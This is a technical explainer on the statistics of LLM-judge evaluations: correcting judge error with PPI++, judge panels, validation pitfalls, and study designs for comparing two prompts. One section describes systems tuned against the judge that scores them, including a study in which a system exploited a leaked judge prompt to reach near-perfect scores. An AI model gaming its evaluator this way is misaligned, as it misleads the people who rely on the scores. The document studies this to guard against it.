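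Results were less extreme on law and engineering questions, but the law result shows that a raw comparison can be right by accident. Mistral Large estimated the models' accuracy on law at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The two errors almost cancelled, so the estimated gap of 2.5 points was close to the true 2.6. On engineering, the same judge put Gemma 3 ahead by 9.3 points and the shared correction put it ahead by 20.8, but the true lead was 1.2. The PPI++ intervals contained the true gap in both subjects.

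Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system before relying on a shared correction. This requires human labels for outputs from every system, which cancels much of the reduction in labelling. If J is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the method with the most favourable result.

### How many labels a judge saves

A judge's value in a corrected comparison depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores for one system. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* calculates the effective sample size as

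effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all judged answers)]

ρ² is 0.28 for prompt A and 0.46 for prompt B. With the judge, the 100 human labels for A therefore give the same precision as about 129 human labels would without it, and the 100 for B give the same precision as about 157.

The paper's simulations suggest that a judge is usually worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4. At that level, with 1,000 judged items, the judge made the human labels as informative as 1.57 times as many labels on average, and at least 1.36 times as many. At a ρ² of 0.6, the multiple was about 2.3. At 0.2, the gain was as low as 6%, so the paper advises ignoring judges below that level. For pass-or-fail verdicts and rubric scores, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and 0.2 to about 0.43. Even when a judge meets the 0.4 threshold, its raw scores still need correcting.

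The absolute number of human labels saved can be small. With 30 labels, 300 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 labels. The paper recommends at least 30 labels per system, and its software doesn't report corrected statistics with fewer than 15.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* approaches the same calculation from the planning side. It describes a two-stage sample, in which the judge scores every answer and people then rate a random subset. Because the researcher decides each answer's chance of selection, the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly. The paper's variance formula gives the number of labels needed to match a study with a chosen number of human ratings:

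labels needed = target × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × target / all judged answers)

This is the effective-sample-size formula solved for the number of labels. With a ρ² of 0.7, a researcher needs 65 labels to match 200 human ratings if the judge scores 2,000 answers. Scoring more answers can't reduce that number below 60. With a ρ² of 0.1, scoring more answers hardly helps. Doubling the judged answers from 200 to 400 only reduces the number of labels needed to match 100 ratings from 95 to 92.

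With 500 answers from each prompt, the company would need about 162 human labels for prompt A and 133 for prompt B to match the precision of 200 human ratings per prompt, a total of 295 labels instead of 400. Detecting a small gap between the prompts would still take many human labels. Without pairing, the company would need about 855 human ratings per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point gap, or about 546 with PPI++ and unlimited judge verdicts.

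Researchers can also label more answers of the types that the judge scores less reliably. In one of the paper's examples, the judge scores 500 answers of each of two types, with a ρ² of 0.8 on one type and 0.3 on the other. The best design uses 33 labels for the first type and 61 for the second, for a total of 94. Sampling both types at the same rate would take about 101 labels, so the reduction is modest. The largest reduction the paper reports is 12.9%.

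All of these plans depend on a guess at ρ², usually from a small pilot. If the pilot makes the judge look better than it is, the final result will be less precise than planned. The paper suggests using a cautious value or checking several.

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured how many human labels an LLM judge saves on a search task, where the metric was the share of relevant products among the top four results. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give without the judge. The judgments cost $946, or more than $50 for each extra label. Judging only 3,000 queries gave almost the same precision at about a twentieth of the cost.

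Divekar also compared three versions of a live search system, using 100 human labels and 8,400 judge scores. The raw judge scores couldn't separate the versions, but the corrected scores produced a ranking that a test on real customers confirmed. The winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a random ranking of three versions would be correct one time in six.

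### Recovering an improvement hidden by length bias

In the interview-feedback example in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges*, PPI corrects a bias that the researcher doesn't know about. The judge's bias toward long feedback had hidden a 1.5-point improvement.

The student now scores 15 random pieces of feedback from each version without knowing which version produced them. After correction, the new version is 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The student doesn't need to work out that length caused the problem, because the labels show how far off the judge's scores are for each version.

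Across 60 random draws of the invented data, the average corrected improvement was 1.46 points, compared with 0.24 from the raw scores. The correction reversed the verdict in about 63% of the draws, so a single sample of 15 would not always have changed the student's conclusion.

On the real essays about four topics, the corrected test found a difference between topics 5% of the time across the 300 redrawn validation samples, which is the expected false positive rate for a test at the 5% level when there is no real difference. With the correction, the 30 human scores per topic gave about as much precision as 47 human scores would alone.

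### Why a judge rarely halves the labels needed

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed when it grades a system at least as capable as itself. The theorem covers pass-or-fail scores and assumes a random labelled sample. It applies when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but its agreement rate is no higher than the share of the system's answers that are good. An unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) then needs at least half as many human labels as it would without the judge, however many verdicts the judge provides.

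In the first step of the proof, Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that PPI++ with the best weight can't be improved on. Without more information about individual questions, no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number.

The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half under the theorem's condition. Dorner and colleagues write ρ² in terms of the judge's agreement, its specificity and the system's true rate, then find how large it can get. If the judge catches every bad answer and its agreement equals the system's true rate, ρ² approaches one half as both rates approach 100%.

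Suppose 90 of a system's 100 answers are good, and the judge agrees with the raters on 90 of the 100. At best, the judge fails all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones. Half the answers it fails are then good, so the company still needs people to tell them apart. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the raters' labels, ρ², is 0.44, so combining the two gives at most the precision of 1.8 times as many human labels alone.

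On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues graded one model against another model's answers instead of the answer key. The possible gain was often well below a factor of two. It exceeded two only when the leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts helped a little, and the gain then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B as well. In the earlier studies they review, correction rarely made a set of labels more useful than one 1.5 times its size.

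The limit doesn't apply if grading is much easier than the task. In a more general version of the theorem, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it could make the human labels as useful as up to four times as many.

The company's judge doesn't meet the original condition, because its agreement with the raters (81.0% on A's answers and 87.6% on B's) is higher than the share of answers that are good (70% and 76%). Even so, with unlimited judge verdicts, the company's human labels would be only as informative as 1.4 times as many labels for A and 1.8 times as many for B. Comparisons between closely matched systems often don't meet the condition either, because each system wins about half the time and most judges agree with people more often than that. If such a judge is equally accurate whichever system people prefer, it needs about 85% agreement to halve the number of human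 labels required.

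## Design mistakes that mix validation with comparison

The corrections for judge error need human labels for answers from every system in the comparison. Researchers without those labels often defend a ranking with evidence that may be sound but supports a different claim, such as a validation on a different system's answers or agreement among several judges.

### Validating on one system and ranking others

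*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents remember long records of their own actions. Its judge, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. Human annotators labelled 300 answers, 50 from each of six kinds of task, and the judge matched 92.7% of their labels. Its sensitivity and specificity were both about 0.93, and its kappa, calculated from the counts, was 0.83.

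All 300 answers came from GPT-5.2. The paper mainly compares 16 memory and retrieval systems built on Qwen3-32B, and the annotators saw no answers from any of them.

Zhao and colleagues also had four other models judge the same 300 answers, and found that these models agreed with the original judge 84.7% to 92.8% of the time. They cite this as support for their claim that "method rankings are not sensitive to the choice of judge". But the answers all came from one system, GPT-5.2, so they can't test a ranking. Two judges could agree on these answers and still differ in how leniently they treat one of the memory systems.

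The validation shows that the judge's prompt works, that the judge applies reference answers accurately to GPT-5.2's output, and that its errors there aren't specific to one model family. It also makes a very large error on the other systems less likely. The paper's own system, AMA-Agent, scored 57.2%, and a rival, MemoRAG, scored 46.1%. If the two were equally good and the judge's sensitivity was the same for both, its specificity would have to be about 20 points lower on AMA-Agent's answers to produce that 11.1-point lead. A difference of about 2 points would be enough to produce MemoRAG's 1.3-point lead over another rival, HippoRAG2.

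There is also evidence for AMA-Agent that doesn't depend on the judge. Zhao and colleagues gave six memory systems to agents that played a text game and queried databases, then counted how often the agents succeeded. AMA-Agent came first on both tasks.

Another check is less convincing. The paper reruns six systems with different underlying models and says that their order is preserved. AMA-Agent does stay first, but HippoRAG2 falls from second with Qwen3-32B to fifth with GPT-5-mini. (The GPT-5-mini test also used different questions, and neither rerun changed the judge.)

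The same 300 human labels would have been more useful if they had covered 100 random answers from each of the three leading systems. Zhao and colleagues could then have estimated the judge's errors on each system and corrected the scores. Without those labels, they can still report that AMA-Agent scores highest with this judge.

### Borrowing an agreement figure

Suppose the company skips its own validation and cites GPT-4's 85% agreement with human raters on MT-Bench. That figure measures how often an older judge, choosing between two general-purpose answers, made the same choice as human raters, mostly graduate students, with ties left out. The company's judge instead passes or fails replies to customers. Even if both judges were the same model, the figure wouldn't show how often the company's raters would agree with its judge.

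The choice of raters alone can greatly change how well a judge appears to agree with humans. In the SummEval study by Narayanan, the judge matched the experts fairly well but hardly matched the crowdworkers, and the experts' own average scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better. A paper would therefore be badly wrong to use the expert figure to support the judge for a product aimed at people like the crowdworkers, or to use the crowdworker figure to dismiss the judge.

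Checking the raters' consistency would not have revealed the problem. Each group's average score was reliable, at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, where 1 means no random error. Narayanan suggests also measuring how much of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between the systems that wrote the answers. If almost none does, as with the crowd, the ratings are a poor reference for comparing systems, however reliable they are. But a high share doesn't prove the raters are measuring the right thing.

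Narayanan cites an earlier case in machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked the same systems substantially differently. Few data sets could show such a difference, because few include separate ratings of the same answers from two identifiable groups.

The borrowed number may also use a different measure from the company's, such as exact match instead of kappa.

A published figure is still a good reason to shortlist a judge. The company then needs a sample of its own answers, rated by people suited to its claim. If it also cites the published figure, it should name the judge version, task, raters and coefficient so that readers can see how much the original study differed from the company's.

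### Changing or choosing the judge after scoring begins

A company might score prompt A in March and prompt B in June, after the provider replaced the judge model. Suppose 70% of each prompt's answers are good and both judges have a sensitivity of 0.90, but specificity is 0.60 for the March judge and 0.80 for the June judge. The formula for judged pass rates then gives 75% for A and 69% for B, although the prompts are equally good. Rewriting the rubric between the two rounds can have the same effect. The company can fix this by rescoring A's saved answers with the June judge and rubric.

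Readers have a harder time noticing when a team tries several judges and reports the one with the best result, because the published comparison uses a single judge throughout.

*MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge. The paper presents a system of the same name that writes supportive replies to distressed Reddit users based on their previous posts. Three LLM judges compared its replies with those of other systems. When MindTailor and a rival called MentalAgora both ran on a Gemini model, MindTailor won 51%, 74% or 66% of the comparisons, depending on the judge. A team that picked its judge after seeing these results could have reported either a near tie or a clear win.

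Readers can't correct for this by learning which judge is generous, because that can change when the systems run on a different model. GPT-4o-mini gave MindTailor 51%, the lowest of the three results. But when both systems ran on a Mistral model, GPT-4o-mini gave MindTailor 90%, while DeepSeek's model gave it 75%.

The paper avoids the mistake by reporting results from all three judges for all 17 comparisons. MindTailor won more than half the time in all 51 results. Five evaluators with graduate training in psychology also preferred its replies overall, as did 50 people who rated replies to their own posts. The human ratings support the claim that MindTailor is better, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge.

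Choosing a judge after seeing the comparison results is risky even if no judge is biased. Suppose two prompts are equally good and each of five judges has a 2.5% chance of finding B significantly better. If the judges' errors are unrelated, there is about a 12% chance that at least one will find B significantly better. Real judges share some errors, which lowers this figure, but their biases can raise it a great deal.

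The company should therefore use its development questions to choose its judge, before it scores the final answers. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use one set of human labels to shortlist judges, a second to fit the rule that turns the judges' verdicts into predictions, and a third to choose among the fitted candidates. They test the final choice on a fourth set.

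Trying more candidates uses up more labels. In their analysis, the limit on how much a team can lose by choosing the wrong candidate grows with

√(log of the number of candidates / number of labels used to choose)

Going from 21 candidates to 42 therefore takes about 23% more labels to keep the same limit.

### Treating agreement among judges as validation

Two judges can agree on whether an answer passes and both be wrong, so their agreement rate alone establishes little about the accuracy of either. On AMA-Bench, the main judge was wrong on 7.3% of the 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8%. Since one judge must be wrong whenever the two disagree, GPT-5.4 could have been wrong on almost none of the answers or on as many as 14.5%.

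People trust unanimous panels because independent judges would rarely all make the same mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether LLM judges are independent. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority vote of 100 people.

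Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors]

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

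The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. On two other data sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

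Even with access to the correct answers, established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

These numbers probably understate how well the judges would do on ordinary grading. Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those that people disagreed about most, and counted a judge as wrong even when it sided with a large human minority. Several of the models are also old. But the judges' errors followed a pattern. When all nine were wrong, about half of their errors were calling something a contradiction when most people didn't. A shared tendency like this can favour one system in a comparison, and adding more judges with the same tendency won't remove it.

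Similar results have appeared on other tasks. In the preregistered judge-swap study, all three judges disagreed with the voter at the same time more than four times as often as would be expected if their errors were unrelated. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses false factual claims that a whole panel accepts. It checks approvals that look risky against evidence instead of trusting the panel's agreement.

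Letting judges confer can make their agreement less informative. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues that used 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. When eight models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

In a separate experiment, nine models decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading human reviews. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the conferences presumably relied on the same human reviews for their decisions. The panel was still useful because its ratings matched independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

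Panels have another weakness when they include the models being compared. Arena (2026), which runs the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, reports that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose its own answers 68% of the time. A panel dilutes this preference, but unevenly if it includes three models related to one competitor and none related to the other.

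Human labels can show what a panel of LLM judges gets wrong. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, 14 models judged AI-written feedback on faulty Python programs. Majority voting reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. A correction based on human labels for five of the models that wrote the feedback reduced it to 1.2%, but required about 200 hours of labelling. Rejecting any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges called invalid reduced it to 2.8%. But a team would need human labels to know that its judges were too lenient and that four was a good threshold.

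Zhu, Xie and Rao found that simple ways of combining judges' verdicts were usually the best use of a limited number of labels. They compared these methods with a table of the average human label for each pattern of verdicts. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 tests, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of those 16. With seven judges, many patterns are too rare to give a good estimate of the average label.

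### Improving a system against the judge that will score it

Suppose the company now uses its judge inside the product. The model rewrites each answer until the judge passes it, and only then does the customer see it. If every attempt has the same mix of good and bad answers, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the results are:

| | Answers the raters find good | Answers the judge passes |
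|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 70% | 75% |
| Prompt A, rewritten until passed | 84% | 100% |
| Prompt B | 76% | 73% |
| Prompt B, rewritten until passed | 93% | 100% |

The rewriting improves the answers from both prompts, but the judge overestimates the improvement and can no longer distinguish the two prompts. The judge has already passed every bad answer that remains, so its specificity on the new answers is zero. The earlier validation was accurate for the old answers but doesn't apply to the new ones.

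Tuning a prompt by hand to raise the judge's score has the same effect, but weaker. Some changes improve the answers, while others only make bad answers more likely to pass.

Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how this could affect a whole field. Researchers validate a judge on the search and question-answering systems that exist at the time. Developers then build similar judges into their systems to rank documents or filter training data, and human assessments confirm that the systems improve. But the leaderboard's judge is now scoring systems that already use much the same signal, so a high score may partly reflect that overlap. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword search method, which would give BM25 a perfect score even though it isn't a perfect search method.

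The paper is mainly an argument and doesn't measure how far this has gone. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case in *Insider Knowledge* by deliberately modifying a system that writes answers from retrieved documents so that it would score well with an LLM judge. The modified system could reach near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the list of facts the judge checked for, had leaked or were predictable. The experiment shows how high such scores can go, but not how often developers inflate them by accident.

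Using several judges or varying their prompts offers limited protection, because developers can build the same judges and prompts into their systems. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* also points out that judges from different model families were trained on much of the same text. Dietz argues that developers can't build human judgement into a system in the same way.

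Developers can build an imitation of the judge into the system being tested. A more accurate judge leaves them fewer errors to exploit. Arena says its scoring model, trained on millions of its users' votes, predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than frontier LLM judges, but developers can optimise against this model too. New human ratings of the finished system's answers are much harder to exploit, because they don't exist while developers are tuning the system.

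*Insider Knowledge* recommends hiding the evaluation from developers and using more than one method. The company could tune its prompts with one judge and score the final versions with another. This would help to the extent that the two judges make different errors. The company should also have people rate a random sample of the final answers. For the rewritten answers in the table, 100 ratings per prompt would be just about enough to distinguish 84% from 93%. The original judge couldn't reduce the number of ratings needed, because it gives every answer the same verdict.

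### Keeping an old validation for newer models

A validation can also go out of date even if nobody has optimised against the judge. The company may have validated its judge on last year's model and now want to compare that model with a new one, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges they had trained for grading. They divided the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult maths problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same model, in both orders, and had to pick the right one both times.

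They used three methods to train each of three models as a judge, with only the weaker group's answers as training data. All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. This may be partly because a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing to any judge. But training on the stronger group's answers improved all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so unfamiliarity with those answers also seems to reduce accuracy.

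The retrained judges did almost as well or better on the old answers than the judges trained on those answers, with differences ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. A company that retrains its judge can therefore probably use the new version for both its old and new models, as long as it rescores all the answers.

Singh and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on its training questions with its accuracy on new questions, using new answers in both cases. Accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 tests, by up to 10.2 points. Validating a judge on its training questions will therefore usually overstate its accuracy on new ones.

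A judge that is a few points less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's can reverse a comparison. Suppose 76% of the old model's answers are good and 80% of the new model's are. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on the old model's answers, but 0.84 and 0.74 on the new model's. It then passes 73.2% of the old model's answers and 72.4% of the new model's, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline.

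Singh and colleagues show that a judge that is accurate on one generation of models may not be accurate on the next. They tested only fairly small judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and always compared two answers from the same model, so their results don't show how quickly a large general-purpose judge goes out of date, or whether an outdated judge tends to favour old or new models.

Each time the company adds a model, it should have people label a random sample of that model's answers. A sample of 100 is too small to test reliably whether the judge has become less accurate, because the judge's measured agreement with the raters would have a standard error of more than 3 points. The company would do better to use the labels to correct the new model's score, since it can do that without first deciding whether the old validation still holds. The raters may also find mistakes that the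 rubric doesn't cover, an example of the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed.

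## Which design supports which claim

A company can avoid most of these mistakes by first deciding which claim it wants to make, because each claim needs a different study. Suppose the company has prompts A and B, 500 new customer questions, some older questions for development, and money for 300 human labels. A label is one rater's verdict on one answer.

### Validation only

This design supports a claim such as "On answers like these, our judge agreed with our raters 84% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 85% of the time."

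1. Choose raters who suit the claim, and decide how far the judge may fall short of them before it fails.
2. Have them label both prompts' answers to 30 older questions (60 labels). Use these to settle the rubric and adjust the judge.
3. Freeze the rubric and the judge's model version, prompt, settings and pass mark.
4. Draw 90 of the new questions at random and have a rater label both answers to each (180 labels). Have a second rater label 60 of the same answers independently. Hide the prompt and the judge's verdict from both.
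5. Run the judge on the 180 answers and calculate its agreement with the raters, along with Cohen's kappa. Calculate the same figures between the two raters.

The result counts against the judge if its agreement rate is lower than the raters' by more than the margin set in step 1. With these numbers, the difference between the two rates is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the study can detect a poor judge but can't show that a judge is as good as a person. If the company wants to run the alternative annotator test, it could instead have three raters label the same 80 answers.

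If the rubric has several criteria, each needs its own result. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria.

### Comparison only

Here the sentence is "On questions like these, under this rubric, B scores higher than A on this judge." It needs no human labels.

1. Refine both prompts on the older questions, with similar effort. NAAIMES suggests trying things out by hand on two to five items before moving to a larger tuning set.
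2. Write down the analysis, including the rule for unreadable verdicts. NAAIMES considers it best practice to approve the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before starting work with the model to be tested.
3. Freeze both prompts, the judge and the rubric.
4. Generate both answers to all 500 new questions, save them, and have the judge score them in one run.
5. Calculate the paired difference in pass rates and its 95% interval.

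An interval entirely on A's side of zero contradicts the claim, and one that includes zero does not support it. The interval for the company's own comparison included zero, so the company can't make the claim for either prompt.

The phrase "questions like these" extends the claim beyond the 500 questions the company used. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The company's interval treats its 500 questions as a sample from that population, so it supports the broader claim.

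People should still read some raw answers. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that manual audits found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The letter also warns that a provider may withdraw the judge model, and recommends a written plan for replacing it.

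### Validation and comparison combined

To write "Our raters would find more of B's answers good than A's", the company needs human labels for both prompts.

1. Choose the raters and decide how large a gap would justify switching prompts.
2. Use 60 labels on older questions to settle the rubric and the judge, as in the validation.
3. Freeze the prompts, rubric, judge and analysis.
4. Generate both answers to all 500 new questions and have the judge score all 1,000 answers.
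5. Draw 120 of the questions at random. Have raters label both answers to each (240 labels) without seeing the prompt or the judge's verdict.
6. Estimate the gap by applying PPI++ to the paired differences, and report its 95% interval.

An interval entirely below zero would mean that the raters favour A. If the interval includes zero, the result is inconclusive, and the company shouldn't report that the prompts are equally good.

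If the judge predicts the human raters' labels badly, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* allows either analysing the human labels alone or improving the judge and testing it again on different data.

Fiedler notes that if the provider withdraws the judge, a new one can score the same human-labelled answers, so the company doesn't have to pay the raters again.

A claim that raters "prefer" B needs a slightly different study, in which raters see both answers and choose one. This takes one label per question instead of two, so the same 240 labels would cover 240 questions. The judge would also have to choose between the two answers.

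### How far 300 labels go

To see how precise each design would be, suppose raters would find both answers good on 300 of the 500 questions, only A's on 50, only B's on 80 and neither on 70. Suppose also that the squared correlation (ρ²) between the judge's paired differences and the raters' is 0.3.

| Design | Development labels | Final labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation only | 60 | 240 (180 answers, 60 of them rated twice) | About 5 points on the judge's agreement |
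| Comparison only | 0 | 0 | 4.7 points on the judged gap |
| Combined | 60 | 240 (both answers to 120 questions) | 8.0 points on the raters' gap |
| Human ratings only | 0 | 300 (both answers to 150 questions) | 8.1 points on the raters' gap |

The combined design is hardly more precise than human ratings alone, because the judge's contribution only just makes up for the 60 labels used to develop it. With 500 questions, ρ² must be about 0.26 to offset the loss of those labels. This comparison slightly understates the judge's benefit, since raters would need some practice answers in either case. Neither design would usually detect the true 6-point gap.

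If the company already has the judge and can spend all 300 labels on the final study, the margin falls to 7.2 points. With a much better judge (ρ² of 0.7), 2,000 questions and the same 240 final labels, the margin would be 5.3 points, and the study would detect the 6-point gap more than half the time.

The company should therefore do without a judge if it has only about 150 questions, since raters can grade them all. It should also do without one if the raters often disagree with each other, or if it would have to build the judge for a single decision and has no reason to expect a ρ² well above 0.26.

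### What to report

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Fiedler proposes seven rules for studies that use a judge:

1. State what the estimate is meant to measure and whether it uses raw or corrected scores.
2. Treat scoring one model and comparing two as separate tasks.
3. Give the number of human labels and say whether the models share them.
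4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of randomness they cover.
5. Report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, with intervals.
6. For a comparison, also report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
7. Weaken the claim if these figures look bad.

The checklist in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* covers more of how a study was done. Under it, researchers report how they built the judge, recruited the raters, chose the answers to label and combined the ratings, as well as how well the raters agreed. They also report the judge's exact version and prompt, the correction method and the effective sample size.

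For judge quality, this checklist requires ρ² for each system, while Fiedler requires J. ρ² shows how much the judge adds to the human labels. A difference in J between the two prompts is a reason not to correct one prompt's scores with the other's labels. The combined design provides labels for both prompts, so the company can report both measures without collecting more.

Official guidance is less specific about judge error. In July 2026, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposed confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, one model gets 83 of 100 questions right and another gets 87, and their intervals overlap, so there may be no reason to think the second is better. That is right for 100 questions, but overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference is statistically insignificant. With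 the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the intervals would still overlap slightly, but the difference would be significant even in an unpaired test.

The institute also asks evaluators to disclose the judge's prompt and version and how far people audited its verdicts. It suggests that human spot checks can catch and correct systematic errors. But correcting only the checked answers leaves the same errors in the rest, so evaluators have to use the human labels to correct the estimate for all the answers. If the company only replaced the judge's verdicts with the raters' on a random 100 answers from each prompt, A would typically still lead, by 74.0% to 73.8%.

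In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, and requested comments through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's sections on measuring uncertainty, sharing evaluation details and qualifying claims. The draft cautions that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format", even though these can shift results systematically. A NIST report by Keller and colleagues offers statistical models for evaluation results which, according to NIST's summary, separate variation between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. Judge error adds further uncertainty.

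The recommendations differ most on whether to correct the judge's scores:

| | Human check of the judge | Statistical correction |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* | Random sample from every system | Always, however high the agreement |
| Fiedler | Labels for each system, unless there is evidence that systems can share them | Necessary in the cases studied, but not always sufficient |
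| NAAIMES | Representative sample | Evaluators "may" consider it |
| Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Spot checks, with their extent disclosed | None specified |

Much of this disagreement disappears once the claim is clear. If the company writes that raters would find more of B's answers good, the correction that NAAIMES makes optional should be required, because a validated judge can still rank the prompts in the wrong order. If the company writes only that B scores higher on its judge, there is nothing to correct. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* says that researchers should never report judge scores without agreement figures, except in studies of the judges themselves. A comparison without human labels arguably fits that exception if its conclusion is about the judge.

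### Everyday prompt changes

Collecting new human labels for every prompt edit may be impractical. At two minutes per label, 300 labels take ten hours, and a team may change its prompt twice a week. Official guidance offers little help. NAAIMES leaves open what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise, while the Canadian institute says that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* says that checking a judge's agreement with human raters and then relying on the judge may be adequate for low-stakes benchmarking, but not for uses such as monitoring clinical quality.

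For a low-stakes change that is easy to reverse, the company can reasonably run the comparison alone, with a judge it has already validated on similar answers. It should act only on large leads. Suppose 70% of each prompt's answers are good, but the judge puts B 12 points ahead. Judge error alone would produce that lead only if the judge's specificity were 40 points lower on B's answers than on A's, or its sensitivity 17 points higher. A false 3-point lead would need a difference of 10 points in specificity or about 4 in sensitivity, so the company should treat a lead that small as a tie and keep the cheaper prompt.

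An edit that makes every answer shorter or more cheerful is more likely to change the judge's error rates than an edit that corrects a delivery date.

The company could report: "B's pass rate with our automatic judge was 12 percentage points higher than A's on 500 questions (95% interval 7 to 17). No human has rated B's answers." It shouldn't write that B is better or that customers prefer it. If the company mentions the earlier validation, it should say which prompt's answers the raters saw.

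Having people rate a few answers after each edit is still worthwhile. Labelling both answers to 15 random questions takes about an hour. The margin of error on the gap raters find between the two prompts would be about 26 points, so this would detect only a very large drop in quality. But after ten edits, the company would have 300 labels and a rough idea of whether the judge's error rates change from one prompt to the next. Fiedler accepts that models can share labels once a judge has proved stable across them, and the same reasoning applies to prompts.

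If the company keeps whichever version its judge prefers each time it edits the prompt, after a few months it will in effect have tuned the prompt to the judge. It should therefore occasionally run the combined design to compare the current prompt with the one it used several months earlier. If the edits have really helped, the gap between those two prompts will probably be larger than the gain from any one edit, so 300 labels are more likely to be enough to detect it.
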